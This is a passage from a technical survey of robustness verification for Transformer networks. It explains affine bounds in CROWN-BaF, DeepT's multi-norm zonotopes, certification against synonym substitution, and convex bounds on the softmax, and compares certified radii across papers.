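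The example also shows a weakness of the mean gap as a standard. The mean gap averages over the whole box, but the pair $(q,k)$ can only move along one diagonal. One end of that diagonal, at $d=0.5$, is the corner where the upper plane is loosest. The plane lies 1 above the true product there, four times the mean gap of 0.25. The plane on the bottom row has the same problem at the other end, at $d=-0.5$.

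### From products to the softmax

An attention score is a sum of products, one for each pair of matching entries in the query and key vectors. Adding up the products' lower planes gives a lower bound on the score, and adding up their upper planes gives an upper bound. The gap between these two bounds is the sum of the gaps between each product's planes.

The softmax also requires a division, for which checking the four corners of the box is not enough. For a fixed positive $x$, the quotient $x/y$ is a curved function of $y$, so the smallest gap can lie partway along an edge. Shi and colleagues avoid this problem by bounding $1/y$ first, as a function of one variable, and then using the planes for the product of $x$ and $1/y$. The paper's numerical example for $x/y$ puts the smallest gap at the centre of the box, which can't be right, because for fixed $y$ the gap is linear in $x$ and so takes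 its smallest value at an end of the range of $x$.

The whole softmax then takes four steps:

1. For each score $t$ in $[l,u]$, bound $e^t$ from above by the chord between its endpoints and from below by a tangent.
2. Add these bounds over all the words to get affine bounds on the denominator.
3. Bound the reciprocal of the denominator from above by a chord and from below by the tangent at the midpoint of its range.
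4. Apply the planes for a product to the exponential of the score and the reciprocal.

To keep the lower bound on the denominator positive, the tangents in the first step must stay above zero. The tangent to $e^t$ at a point $a$ is $e^a(1+t-a)$, which is positive at $t=l$ only if $a<l+1$. Shi and colleagues therefore place the point of tangency at

$$a=\min\!\left(\frac{l+u}{2},\;l+1-\Delta\right),$$

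where $\Delta$ is a small number such as 0.01. For narrow ranges this is just the midpoint, and the bound is excellent. With two scores in [−0.1, 0.1], the tangents put the denominator at no less than 1.80, and its true minimum is 1.81. For wider ranges the condition starts to bite. With two scores in [−1, 1], the tangents alone give a lower bound of about 0.02 on a denominator that is never below 0.74, so the bound on the reciprocal rises to about 50, although its true maximum is 1.36. The formula guarantees a finite bound, but not a useful one.

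Finally, the attention output is a sum of weights times values, so the verifier applies the planes for products again and adds the results over the words. It uses the product formula three times in every attention head, for query times key, exponential times reciprocal, and weight times value.

### Forward through attention, backward elsewhere

Shi and colleagues avoid a coefficient matrix for every pair of positions by working forward instead of backward inside the attention layer. For each query, key and value entry, the verifier stores a lower and an upper expression in terms of the perturbed embeddings. It substitutes these into the planes that bound the products, choosing the lower or upper expression according to the sign of each coefficient, and obtains bounds on the scores in the same terms. It continues this way through the softmax and the weighted sum. The expressions refer only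 to the words that may change, not to all the positions in the layer below.

For the rest of the network, the verifier works backward as in CROWN. To bound a neuron in a feed-forward part, it substitutes linear bounds layer by layer until it reaches the output of the nearest attention layer. It then inserts the stored expressions, which relate that output directly to the input, so it can skip all earlier layers. The backward substitution treats each word separately, so other positions enter only when the stored expressions are inserted.

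In a network with $m$ sub-layers and a sentence of $n$ words, full back-substitution needs on the order of $m^2n^2$ matrices. The combined scheme needs about $m^2n$ for the backward stretches and $mn$ for the stored expressions, which saves a factor of $n$. This count assumes that few words are perturbed. The stored expressions have one block of coefficients per perturbed word, so if every word is perturbed, the forward part grows with the square of the sentence length.

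Forward propagation is looser because it fixes bounds before later terms can cancel. Suppose a neuron $h$ satisfies $x\le h\le x+1$, the next layer computes $2h$ and $h$, and the layer after that takes their difference. Forward propagation bounds $2h$ by $[2x,\,2x+2]$ and $h$ by $[x,\,x+1]$, so it bounds the difference by $[x-1,\,x+2]$. Backward propagation first simplifies $2h-h$ to $h$ and gets $[x,\,x+1]$, which is a third as wide. The scheme works backward through feed-forward layers because their large weights of both signs produce many such cancellations.

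Shi and colleagues measured how the forward step affects precision and running time on the same shrunken networks on which they compared the two older methods. The combined scheme lost negligible precision on networks of this size. Its average certified radii differed from those of full back-substitution by at most about 0.2 per cent, and on one of the two datasets they agreed to three decimal places. It took 24 to 26 seconds, which made it five to seven times faster than full back-substitution and about half as fast as going forward throughout.

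### Layer normalisation without the variance

Standard layer normalisation is $w(x-\mu)/\sigma+b$, with mean $\mu$, standard deviation $\sigma$, and learned $w$ and $b$. The method can bound this too, using chords and tangents for the squares, the square root and the reciprocal, and then the planes for a product. The resulting bounds are so loose that Shi and colleagues trained their main networks with $w(x-\mu)+b$ instead. They also trained networks with no normalisation. The table gives the average certified radius in the Euclidean norm for one perturbed word, with each network's accuracy in brackets. SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, consists of sentences from film reviews.

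| Network | Standard | Without the division | No normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | 0.019 (91.7%) | 0.483 (91.5%) | 0.447 (91.4%) |
| Yelp, 2 layers | 0.002 (92.0%) | 0.149 (91.5%) | 0.154 (91.5%) |
| SST, 1 layer | 0.013 (83.0%) | 0.454 (83.2%) | 0.447 (83.0%) |
| SST, 2 layers | 0.003 (82.5%) | 0.315 (83.5%) | 0.306 (83.5%) |

Removing the division from normalisation changes accuracy by at most one percentage point, while the radius rises about 25-fold on the one-layer Yelp network. The rise from 0.1 to 48 per cent of the distance to the nearest word that changes the answer overstates the improvement, because the two networks' embedding spaces have different scales. That word is 15.4 away on average with standard normalisation and 1.0 away without the division.

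Zhang, Shen and colleagues also removed the division in *GaLileo* (2024), as did Liu and colleagues in 2026 for the networks they trained with up to six layers.

### Certified radii

For the main experiments, Shi and colleagues trained networks of one to three layers from scratch to classify text as positive or negative. Each network had four attention heads and 512 units in the feed-forward part, and represented each word with 256 numbers. They left out large pre-trained models such as BERT, which they considered too hard to verify tightly at the time.

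They tested each network on ten random sentences that it classified correctly. For one perturbed word, the sentences had at most 32 words, and the verifier computed a radius for each position. For two perturbed words, the sentences had at most 16 words, and the verifier computed a radius for each pair of positions. The radii below are averages, measured in the Euclidean norm. The third column compares the one-word radius with the distance to the nearest vocabulary word that changes the answer.

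| Network | Radius, one word | Share of distance | Radius, two words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | 0.483 | 48% | 0.290 |
| Yelp, 2 layers | 0.149 | 14% | 0.078 |
| Yelp, 3 layers | 0.072 | 7% | 0.035 |
| SST, 1 layer | 0.454 | 69% | 0.229 |
| SST, 2 layers | 0.315 | 50% | 0.149 |
| SST, 3 layers | 0.173 | 29% | 0.083 |

On Yelp, the one-word radii from affine bounds are about 1,600 times as large as those from interval bound propagation for a one-layer network, 680,000 times for two layers, and 100 million times for three. Interval bound propagation is a weak baseline, but the comparison shows that affine bounds still certify radii of a meaningful size where the interval radii are nearly zero. The interval radii are just as small for two words, at 0.00000000044 on the three-layer Yelp network.

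The one-word radius still shrinks with depth, falling by 85 per cent on Yelp and 62 per cent on SST from one layer to three. Perturbing a second word also shrinks the radius, by roughly half in most rows, although the one-word and two-word columns come from different sets of sentences.

Shi and colleagues argue that the quality is similar to what verifiers achieve on simpler networks, where the best known upper limit on the safe radius is often about ten times the certified one. This is fair for the shallow networks and all the SST networks. But on the three-layer Yelp network, the distance to the nearest answer-changing word is 15 times the certified radius in the Euclidean norm and 53 times in the $\ell_1$ norm. Ten sentences per setting is also a small sample, even with every position tested.

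### Do the bounds reflect which words matter?

Shi and colleagues tested whether the words with small certified radii determine a sentence's sentiment, because a bound could be sound and much larger than the interval bound but still reveal little about the network. For a one-layer network, they divided each word's radius by the length of its embedding, then identified the word with the smallest result as the most important and the word with the largest as the least important.

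SST suits this test because it has human sentiment labels for individual words, from 0 (very negative) to 4 (very positive). The researchers used the distance of a word's label from the neutral value of 2 as its true importance. They compared three ways of ranking the words in 100 sentences: by certified radius, by the distance to the nearest word that changes the answer, and by the size of the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes under very small changes to the embedding.

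| Ranking by | Importance of the top word | Importance of the bottom word |
|---|---|---|
| Certified radius | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Distance to nearest answer-changing word | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Gradient | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The certified radius does best at identifying both the most and the least important words, and its advantage is by far the clearest for the least important. The words it ranks lowest are almost all neutral, whereas the gradient's lowest-ranked words are nearly as emotional as its highest-ranked ones. On ten Yelp reviews, the top words by certified radius included "terrible", "great", "slow" and "perfect", and the bottom ones were mostly full stops and "the". Shi and colleagues' explanation is that a gradient describes the network only very close to the original sentence, while a certificate holds over a whole region.

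This is evidence that the radii reflect a real property of a one-layer network, but not that they are tight, because the ranking would be the same if every radius were ten times too small. The researchers did not run the test on their deeper networks, where the bounds are looser.

### Still the baseline in 2026

The method has remained the standard of comparison for products in attention. Huang and colleagues call it the state of the art for inner products and use it as their baseline. Liu and colleagues built their verifier on its code and compared against it, including on TinyBERT, a small pre-trained model with four layers. Both groups keep its overall scheme and change how the verifier chooses the planes.

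The softmax has drawn more criticism. *GaLileo* attributes much of the method's imprecision to bounding the exponentials, the reciprocal and the product separately, which ignores dependencies between the softmax's inputs. Wei and colleagues, in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023), bound the softmax directly but use existing methods, including this one, for the products. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, in *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), object that existing verifiers choose softmax bounds without regard to the property being proved.

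Radii from different papers are not directly comparable, even for the same method. When Huang and colleagues trained new networks to the 2020 design and ran the baseline on them, the average radius was 0.130 instead of 0.072 for the three-layer Yelp network, and 0.307 instead of 0.483 for the one-layer network. The networks and test sentences differed, so showing that one method improves on another requires running both on the same networks and sentences. Later papers also disagree about how the method compares with the zonotopes that Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues introduced in *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (2021). *GaLileo* describes the zonotopes as more precise but slower, while Huang and colleagues describe them as more efficient but no better in their verification results.

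## Zonotopes adapted to word perturbations (2021)

Bonaert and colleagues presented DeepT at PLDI, a programming languages conference, in 2021. DeepT propagates zonotopes forward through the whole Transformer without backward substitution.

With affine bounds, forward propagation was looser than back-substitution. In the earlier example with $x\le h\le x+1$, it bounded $2h-h$ between $x-1$ and $x+2$. A zonotope writes the neuron as $h=x+0.5+0.5e$. Because both terms share the same $e$, $2h-h$ simplifies to $h$ and the range stays $[x,x+1]$. A forward pass with zonotopes therefore gets much of the cancellation that affine bounds get only through back-substitution. However, a zonotope must enclose every nonlinear function between two parallel lines, whereas affine bounds can choose the lower and upper lines independently.

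### Noise symbols with a joint limit

An ordinary zonotope lets every noise symbol range over [−1, 1] independently of the others, so it cannot represent a Euclidean ball. It has to start from a shape such as the surrounding cube. DeepT's multi-norm zonotope adds a group of symbols that share one limit:

$$x_i=c_i+\sum_j a_{ij}\,\varphi_j+\sum_j b_{ij}\,e_j,\qquad \|\varphi\|_p\le 1,\qquad |e_j|\le 1 .$$

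The symbols $\varphi_j$ describe the perturbation of the input, and the classical symbols $e_j$ describe everything else. If one word's embedding may move within a Euclidean ball of radius $\epsilon$, the verifier represents the ball exactly by setting the $i$-th entry of the embedding to its original value plus $\epsilon\varphi_i$.

The range of a neuron follows from the dual norm introduced earlier. The two groups of symbols vary independently, so their largest contributions add up:

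$$c_i-\|a_i\|_q-\|b_i\|_1\;\le\;x_i\;\le\;c_i+\|a_i\|_q+\|b_i\|_1,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1 .$$

Take $x=1+3\varphi_1+4\varphi_2+2e_1$. If the Euclidean norm of $\varphi$ is at most 1, $3\varphi_1+4\varphi_2$ can contribute at most $\sqrt{9+16}=5$, so $x$ lies in [−6, 8]. If $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ were classical symbols, they could contribute up to 7, and the range would be [−8, 10]. If the $\ell_1$ norm of $\varphi$ is at most 1, they can contribute only 4, and the range is [−5, 7].

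The difference grows with the number of dimensions. A neuron that sums all 256 entries of a perturbed word can change by at most $16\epsilon$ under a Euclidean perturbation and $\epsilon$ under an $\ell_1$ perturbation, but a classical zonotope built on the cube gives a bound of $256\epsilon$ in both cases.

Linear maps act on the coefficients and lose no precision. Each nonlinear operation adds classical symbols for its own error and leaves the $\varphi_j$ in place, so the bounds at the last layer can still use the shape of the original ball. For an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation, limiting the $\varphi_j$ jointly is the same as limiting each one separately, so the multi-norm zonotope is an ordinary zonotope. Any advantage DeepT has in that case must come from its rules for attention.

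### Multiplying two zonotopes

Write $\xi$ for all the noise symbols together. The product of two zonotope expressions is

$$(c_1+u\cdot\xi)(c_2+v\cdot\xi)=c_1c_2+(c_1v+c_2u)\cdot\xi+(u\cdot\xi)(v\cdot\xi).$$

Everything except the last term is already a zonotope expression, and DeepT keeps it exactly. It encloses the last term in an interval, then represents that interval by a constant and one new classical symbol. For an attention score, it adds the exact parts over all entries of the query and key vectors and encloses the sum of the quadratic terms.

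In the running example, $q=1+0.5e$ and $k=1-0.5e$, so $qk=1-0.25e^2$. The result depends on how the verifier treats $e^2$, which differs between DeepT's two variants.

DeepT-Fast bounds the size of each factor in the quadratic term and multiplies the bounds. For classical symbols, the remainder of a score therefore lies within $\pm\sum_k\|u_k\|_1\|v_k\|_1$, where $k$ runs over the entries of the two vectors. For symbols with a joint limit, the matching dual norms replace the $\ell_1$ norm. In the example, the bound is $0.5\times0.5=0.25$. This amounts to letting $e^2$ range over [−1, 1], so the product lies in [0.75, 1.25].

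DeepT-Precise multiplies out the classical symbols and bounds each pair separately. A product of two different symbols can be anywhere in [−1, 1], but a square cannot be negative, so it lies in [0, 1]. In the example this gives [0.75, 1], which is exact.

| Method | Bound on $qk$ at $r=0.5$ | Width for small $r$ | Largest $r$ at which it proves $qk<1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0.25, 2.25] | $4r$ | 0.22 |
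| CROWN-BaF | [0.75, 1.75] | $4r^2$ | 0.41 |
| DeepT-Fast | [0.75, 1.25] | $2r^2$ | 0.71 |
| DeepT-Precise | [0.75, 1] | $r^2$ | no limit |

DeepT-Precise is exact here only because there is a single symbol. With two symbols, the square $(e_1+e_2)^2$ lies in [0, 4], but DeepT-Precise bounds $e_1^2$, $2e_1e_2$ and $e_2^2$ separately and gives [−2, 4]. The lower bound is loose because the mixed term can reach −2 only when both squares equal 1.

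DeepT-Precise also adds up the coefficients of each pair of noise symbols over all entries of the two vectors before taking absolute values, so opposite terms cancel. If the query is $(e_1,e_1)$ and the key is $(e_2,-e_2)$, their dot product is $e_1e_2-e_1e_2=0$. DeepT-Precise gets 0, while DeepT-Fast bounds each entry's contribution by 1 and gets [−2, 2].

This precision takes a lot of computation. With 10,000 classical symbols, there are about 50 million mixed pairs for every attention score, whereas the fast variant handles each symbol once per vector entry. The refinement also applies only to pairs of classical symbols. If the perturbation $d$ in the running example comes from an $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ ball, DeepT represents it with a $\varphi$ symbol, and both variants return [0.75, 1.25]. Under such a perturbation, the variants are therefore equally precise on the query-key products in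 the first attention layer. They can differ later, once nonlinear operations have introduced classical symbols.

### Exponentials and reciprocals

For the exponential on a range $[l,u]$, DeepT uses a tangent as the lower line and a line of the same slope through the upper endpoint as the upper line. If $t$ is the point of tangency and $\lambda=e^t$ is the slope, then

$$e^x=\lambda x+\tfrac12\bigl(e^u-\lambda u+e^t-\lambda t\bigr)+\tfrac12\bigl(e^u-\lambda u-e^t+\lambda t\bigr)\,e_{\text{new}} .$$

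This equation means that for every $x$ in the range, some value of $e_{\text{new}}$ in [−1, 1] makes the two sides equal.

The narrowest band between parallel lines has the slope of the chord from one endpoint to the other. However, its lower line can dip below zero, and then the reciprocal has no finite bound. DeepT therefore takes

$$t=\min\!\left(\log\frac{e^u-e^l}{u-l},\;\; l+1-\Delta\right)$$

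with a small positive $\Delta$. The second expression is the same safeguard that Shi and colleagues used. On [−1, 1] with $\Delta=0.01$, the chord's slope would be 1.18 and the lower line would reach −0.19. The safeguard reduces the slope to 0.99, which keeps the lower line just above zero and widens the band from 0.56 to 0.73.

The reciprocal on a positive range $[l,u]$ works the same way. The lower line is the tangent at $t$, with slope $-1/t^2$, and the upper line meets the curve at $l$. Choosing $t=\sqrt{lu}$ gives the tangent the same slope as the chord, but the tangent stays positive on the whole range only if $t>u/2$. DeepT therefore sets $t$ to the larger of $\sqrt{lu}$ and $u/2+\Delta$, which differs from $\sqrt{lu}$ only when $u$ is around four times $l$ or more.

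### A softmax with no product inside

The decomposition used in CROWN-BaF ends with a product of an exponential and a reciprocal. DeepT avoids this product with the rearrangement that earlier gave exact bounds on a single weight:

$$\frac{e^{t_i}}{\sum_j e^{t_j}}=\frac{1}{\sum_j e^{t_j-t_i}} .$$

The verifier subtracts the scores, takes exponentials, adds them up and takes one reciprocal. Subtraction is linear, so zonotopes handle it exactly, and any part of the perturbation that affects all scores equally cancels before the first approximation. If $t_1=2e_1$ and $t_2=2e_1+0.1e_2$, each score ranges over about [−2, 2], but their difference is only $0.1e_2$, so each weight stays between about 0.47 and 0.53. Exact bounds based on the two separate ranges would allow weights up to 0.98.

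The rewriting also keeps the upper bound on every weight below 1. The term with $j=i$ is exactly 1, and the rule for exponentials keeps the other terms positive, so the denominator exceeds 1. With two scores ranging independently over [−1, 1], the rules above bound a weight between about 0.001 and 0.996. These bounds are still loose, since the true range is [0.12, 0.88], but the interval version of the original decomposition gave an upper bound of 3.69.

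Each weight now has its own denominator, so for a 32-word sentence, one attention head needs about 32,000 exponentials of score differences, compared with 1,024 exponentials of scores in the original form.

Zhang and colleagues object that CROWN-BaF's softmax bounds neglect dependencies among the inputs, and they make the same objection to DeepT. It is only partly right for DeepT, whose shared symbols capture linear dependence between scores, as the example with $0.1e_2$ shows. But DeepT encloses each exponential separately, without accounting for which combination of errors the whole softmax could produce.

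### Making the weights add up to one

Even with good bounds on each weight, a verifier may allow combinations that don't sum to 1. DeepT removes some of these combinations by imposing the constraint on the noise symbols. Suppose the rules above give these weights for two words:

$$w_1=0.5+0.3e_1+0.1e_2,\qquad w_2=0.5-0.3e_1+0.1e_3 .$$

Their sum is $1+0.1e_2+0.1e_3$. Since the actual weights sum to 1, only symbol values with $e_3=-e_2$ can correspond to an actual input. Substituting this into $w_2$ gives $0.5-0.3e_1-0.1e_2$, and the two expressions now sum to exactly 1.

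If the words have fixed values 10 and 11, the output is $10w_1+11w_2$. Before the substitution, it equals $10.5-0.3e_1+e_2+1.1e_3$ and ranges over [8.1, 12.9], although a weighted average of 10 and 11 must lie in [10, 11]. After the substitution, it equals $10.5-0.3e_1-0.1e_2$ and ranges over [10.1, 10.9]. Adding a constant to both values now shifts the output by exactly that constant, as it does in the real network.

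With more words, the verifier can use the constraint in many ways. The expression $\sum_j w_j-1$ is zero for every real input, so the verifier can add any multiple of it to a weight and choose the multiple that leaves the smallest coefficients.

The constraint can also shrink the range of a symbol. If the weights add up to $1+0.2e_1+0.1e_2$, then $e_1$ must equal $-0.5e_2$, so it lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. This smaller range tightens the bounds on any other value in the network that contains $e_1$.

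Imposing the constraint is sound because every real input corresponds to some choice of symbol values that satisfies it, so the step discards only points that no input produces. The constraint cannot help intervals in the same way, because they have no symbols linking one weight to another.

### Keeping the number of symbols in check

Every nonlinear operation adds symbols, and every value in the network may need a coefficient for each of them. Shi and colleagues used layers with 32 words, 256 numbers per word, four attention heads and 512 units in the feed-forward part. If all positions vary, such a layer adds 32,768 symbols, one for each score, weight, attention output and ReLU. Storing their coefficients for the layer's 8,192 outputs takes about 1.1 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers. By the twelfth layer, the accumulated symbols would require about 13 gigabytes for the word vectors alone.

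DeepT limits this growth by merging the less important symbols. It sums the absolute values of each classical symbol's coefficients over all variables, keeps the symbols with the largest sums, and discards the rest. Each variable then gets one new symbol, whose coefficient is the sum of the absolute values of that variable's discarded coefficients.

Let $x=1+0.5e_1+0.1e_2$ and $y=2+0.5e_1-0.1e_2$. If the verifier merges $e_2$, the expressions become $1+0.5e_1+0.1e_3$ and $2+0.5e_1+0.1e_4$. The ranges of $x$ and $y$ stay the same, but $x+y$ changes from $3+e_1$, with range [2, 4], to $3+e_1+0.1e_3+0.1e_4$, with range [1.8, 4.2]. Merging loses no precision on single values at first, but it removes shared symbols that could have cancelled later.

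Merging symbols at the start of every layer keeps the number carried into the layer fixed, however deep the network is. A lower limit on this number saves memory but reduces precision. The $\varphi$ symbols don't need merging because no operation creates new ones.

### Radii and running times

Bonaert and colleagues report average certified radii 28 times larger than those of Shi and colleagues' affine method, then the state of the art. Like Shi and colleagues' main experiments, theirs used networks whose layer normalisation omitted the division.

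An independent rerun by Zhang and colleagues shows that the size of the advantage depends strongly on depth. They ran DeepT on Yelp networks with 128 numbers per word, four attention heads and 128 hidden units in the feed-forward part. For CROWN-BaF, they report average radii for one perturbed word on Yelp networks of the same width with three and six layers.

| Layers | Norm | CROWN-BaF | DeepT | Ratio |
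|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $\ell_1$ | 0.573 | 0.795 | 1.4 |
| 3 | $\ell_2$ | 0.137 | 0.194 | 1.4 |
| 3 | $\ell_\infty$ | 0.015 | 0.021 | 1.4 |
| 6 | $\ell_1$ | 0.022 | 0.243 | 11 |
| 6 | $\ell_2$ | 0.0056 | 0.088 | 16 |
| 6 | $\ell_\infty$ | 0.00058 | 0.011 | 19 |

The two columns come from separate experiments, so the test sentences may differ. Another experiment by the same researchers gives an idea of how much this could matter. They ran CROWN-BaF on three groups of ten Yelp sentences, grouped by length, and the average Euclidean radius ranged from 0.128 to 0.157 with three layers and from 0.0047 to 0.010 with six. DeepT's six-layer radius is still almost nine times the largest of these averages. Its three-layer advantage is less certain, since its radius is only about 1.2 times the largest average.

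An average factor of 28 is thus plausible for deep networks but not for three-layer ones. On Yelp, DeepT still certified a Euclidean radius of 0.025 at twelve layers, 3.5 times smaller than at six layers. *GaLileo* contains no CROWN-BaF result for a twelve-layer Yelp network, but on SST's film-review sentences, CROWN-BaF's radius fell 22-fold between six and twelve layers.

The difference in forward propagation may explain these figures. CROWN-BaF pushes affine bounds forward through every attention layer, where the gap between the lower and upper expressions has no symbol attached and so cannot cancel. DeepT attaches a symbol to each error, which allows the same error to cancel when two paths through the network meet. Each additional layer provides more opportunities for this cancellation. The sum-to-one constraint and the rewritten softmax may also contribute, but the figures don't separate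 their effects.

DeepT was slower than CROWN-BaF in the rerun. With three layers, DeepT took about 24 seconds to find one word's certified radius, while CROWN-BaF took 5.5 seconds. With six layers, DeepT took about 49 seconds and CROWN-BaF took 23 to 29. With twelve layers, DeepT took 92 to 112 seconds, so its time grows roughly in proportion to depth. CROWN-BaF's time grew faster, from about 6 seconds with three layers to about 54 with twelve on SST, because it has to substitute backward separately for many intermediate layers.

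Better use of the hardware can also shorten verification. In *Faith*, Feng, Tang and colleagues (2022) sped up the computation of affine lower and upper bounds on GPUs by a factor of 2.1 to 3.4, mainly by combining operations that would otherwise read the same data from memory several times. In their profile of an existing verifier, the dot products in attention took about 45 per cent of the time. The bounds and the certified radii stay the same.

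### Two verdicts on DeepT's precision

The conflicting descriptions of DeepT's speed and precision rest on different baselines.

Zhang and colleagues compare DeepT with CROWN-BaF and call DeepT more precise but slower. Their own figures support this at three and six layers, most clearly at six.

Huang and colleagues instead compare DeepT with the approach "based on backward propagation", and call DeepT more efficient but no better in its results. If they mean full back-substitution, this largely explains the disagreement about speed. Full back-substitution took five to seven times as long as CROWN-BaF on the shrunken networks of 2020, while DeepT took about 4.4 times as long as CROWN-BaF at three layers. These ratios come from different networks and machines, but they suggest that DeepT is slower than CROWN-BaF and faster than full back-substitution, so both statements about speed can be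 true.

The disagreement about precision is harder to settle. Full back-substitution cancels terms across the whole network, as zonotopes do, and it isn't restricted to parallel lines, so it could match or beat DeepT on deep networks where CROWN-BaF does badly. But on the shrunken networks, full back-substitution and CROWN-BaF produced nearly identical radii. If this also holds for ordinary three-layer networks, where DeepT has a modest advantage over CROWN-BaF, DeepT should have a similar advantage over full back-substitution.

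Huang and colleagues give no figures or depths for their statement, and their experiments stop at three layers and do not include DeepT. The statement may be correct for full back-substitution, but it would be wrong for CROWN-BaF at six layers, where the difference is more than tenfold. A direct test would run DeepT and full back-substitution on the same six-layer networks, with enough memory for full back-substitution.

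### Replacing words with synonyms

A certified radius describes how far an embedding can move, but an attacker replaces words. Bonaert and colleagues therefore also used DeepT to certify sentences against synonym substitution, in which any word can be replaced by any of its listed synonyms and many words can change at once. They describe this as the first such certification of Transformers on long sequences.

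The obvious alternative is enumeration, which runs the network on every combination of synonyms. If ten words in a sentence have four synonyms each, each position has five options, which gives $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, combinations. Twenty such words give about 95 trillion. At one millisecond per combination, checking them all would take about three hours for ten words and 3,000 years for twenty.

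A verifier can instead enclose the embeddings of each word and its synonyms in a box and propagate all the boxes through the network together. If the correct class has the highest score at every point in the resulting shape, no combination of synonyms can change the prediction. Adding another synonym may widen a box, but it doesn't require another run of the network. Each coordinate of a box has its own range, so this application uses classical noise symbols and doesn't depend on the joint limit used for $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ balls.

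DeepT certified a high proportion of sentences that Bonaert and colleagues estimate would take 100 to 1,000 times as long to check by enumeration. Feng and colleagues note that verifying a Transformer typically takes seconds, while running one takes milliseconds. By that rough measure, enumeration is faster for sentences with fewer than about a thousand combinations, and it takes 100 to 1,000 times as long as verification for sentences with between 100,000 and a million. A sentence has that many combinations if it has seven to nine replaceable words with four synonyms each. Running many combinations at once on a GPU would speed up enumeration, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of replaceable words, so verification would still be faster for sentences with a few more of them.

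For short sentences, enumeration also has the advantage of being complete, whereas DeepT can raise false alarms, especially when the embeddings of synonyms are far apart and make the boxes large.

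## Tighter bounds on the softmax (2023 and 2024)

CROWN-BaF and DeepT both split the softmax into simpler steps and approximate each step with straight lines. Each step starts from the loosened result of the one before, so errors build up within a single softmax. The alternative is to treat the softmax as one function of all its scores and approximate it once, with a plane.

### Curved bounds and their tangent planes

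Wei and colleagues took this approach in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (AISTATS 2023). They bound the softmax from below with a convex function and from above with a concave one. A convex function lies above all its tangent planes, so any plane tangent to the lower bound also lies below the softmax. Likewise, any plane tangent to the upper bound lies above the softmax. These planes are sound linear bounds that a verifier such as CROWN can use directly.

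For scores $t_1,\dots,t_n$, write the first attention weight as $w=1/S$, where $S=1+\sum_{j\ne1}e^{t_j-t_1}$. Let $\underline w$ and $\overline w$ be the smallest and largest values that the weight can take when the scores range independently over their intervals. The first pair of bounds keeps the split into exponentials and a reciprocal:

$$\frac{1}{\overline S}\;\le\; w\;\le\;\overline w+\underline w-\overline w\,\underline w\,S .$$

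Here $\overline S$ is $S$ with each exponential replaced by its chord. The upper bound is the chord of the reciprocal between its two extreme values. Because $S$ is convex and has a negative coefficient in the upper bound, that bound is concave without further approximation.

The second pair uses logarithms. Since $\log w=-\log S$ and $-\log S$ is concave, only the final exponential needs a chord:

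$$w\;\le\;\underline w+(\overline w-\underline w)\,\frac{-\log S-\log\underline w}{\log\overline w-\log\underline w} .$$

The matching lower bound is $e^{t_1}$ divided by a sum of chords, one for each exponential $e^{t_j}$ over the range of $t_j$. For two scores, $\underline w^{\,\theta}\,\overline w^{\,1-\theta}$ is a tighter lower bound, where $\theta$ rises from 0 to 1 as $t_2-t_1$ increases from the bottom to the top of its range.

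Wei and colleagues prove that the log-sum-exp upper bound is never looser than the exponential-reciprocal one, which is never looser than the older linear bound. They prove the same order for lower bounds only when there are two scores. The exponential-reciprocal bound is then a weighted harmonic mean of $\underline w$ and $\overline w$, and the log-sum-exp bound is the geometric mean with the same weights, which is always at least as large.

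### Two keys with scores between −1 and 1

Suppose a word attends to two keys and each score can lie anywhere in [−1, 1]. The difference $z=t_1-t_2$ then lies in [−2, 2], and the weight $w$ lies between 0.119 and 0.881. When the scores are equal, $w$ is 0.5, and the methods give the following bounds on $w$ at that point.

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Lines at every step | 0.206 | 0.912 |
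| Exponential-reciprocal | 0.210 | 0.790 |
| Log-sum-exp | 0.324 | 0.665 |

The top row combines the best features of CROWN-BaF and DeepT, and is far better than the naive interval, whose upper end was 3.69. Log-sum-exp still reduces the gap between the two bounds from 0.706 to 0.341. Planes tangent at the midpoint match the curves there, so the verifier keeps this improvement at that point.

The decomposed upper bound is loose because the tangent to the exponential must not go below zero. On this range the tangent falls to zero at one end, so the verifier can prove only that $S$ is at least 1. The resulting upper bound on the weight is 1 at $z=2$ and drops only to 0.825 at $z=-2$, where the true weight is 0.119. The constant 0.881 would be a tighter bound over more than half of the range.

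The problem gets worse with more scores. Wei and colleagues sampled random score vectors, let each score vary by up to 1 in either direction, and measured the mean gap of each bound. For small weights among 16 scores, the decomposed upper bound had a mean gap at least ten times that of the constant $\overline w$, and with 128 scores it was more than 100 times as large. The log-sum-exp upper bound consistently had about half the mean gap of the exponential-reciprocal one.

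No single lower bound was always the tightest. When one word receives more than about 90 per cent of the attention, a variant that measures all scores relative to the highest-scoring word is tighter. It keeps most of the exponentials on the flat part of their curve, where a chord fits closely.

### Share of inputs certified

The curved bounds can also go directly into a convex optimisation solver. Wei and colleagues did this for the softmax at the output of an ensemble of five digit classifiers, to bound how much a perturbation of 4/256 per pixel could worsen the ensemble's probability estimates. The bound on the average loss fell from 0.726 to 0.690, while an attack reached an average loss of 0.407. The calculation took about 92 seconds per image instead of 11.

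They used the tangent planes within CROWN for attention, because products of two varying quantities are hard to express as a convex problem. They tested three networks, each on 500 MNIST images of handwritten digits. The table gives the percentage of images certified when every pixel may change by the stated amount.

| Network | Change per pixel | Lines at every step | Exponential-reciprocal | Log-sum-exp | Log-sum-exp variant |
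|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4/256 | 74.0 | 83.6 | 79.4 | 84.0 |
| Small | 6/256 | 61.2 | 74.6 | 68.6 | 76.4 |
| Medium | 4/256 | 60.0 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| Medium | 6/256 | 11.0 | 34.2 | 39.4 | 46.0 |
| Large | 4/256 | 42.0 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 70.8 |
| Large | 6/256 | 1.6 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 11.6 |

The average share over all nine combinations of network and perturbation, including 5/256, rises from 40 per cent with the old bounds to 63 per cent with the log-sum-exp variant. The exponential-reciprocal planes alone raise it to 57 per cent, although their lower bound hardly differs from the old one in the two-key example, so much of the gain seems to come from fixing the upper bound.

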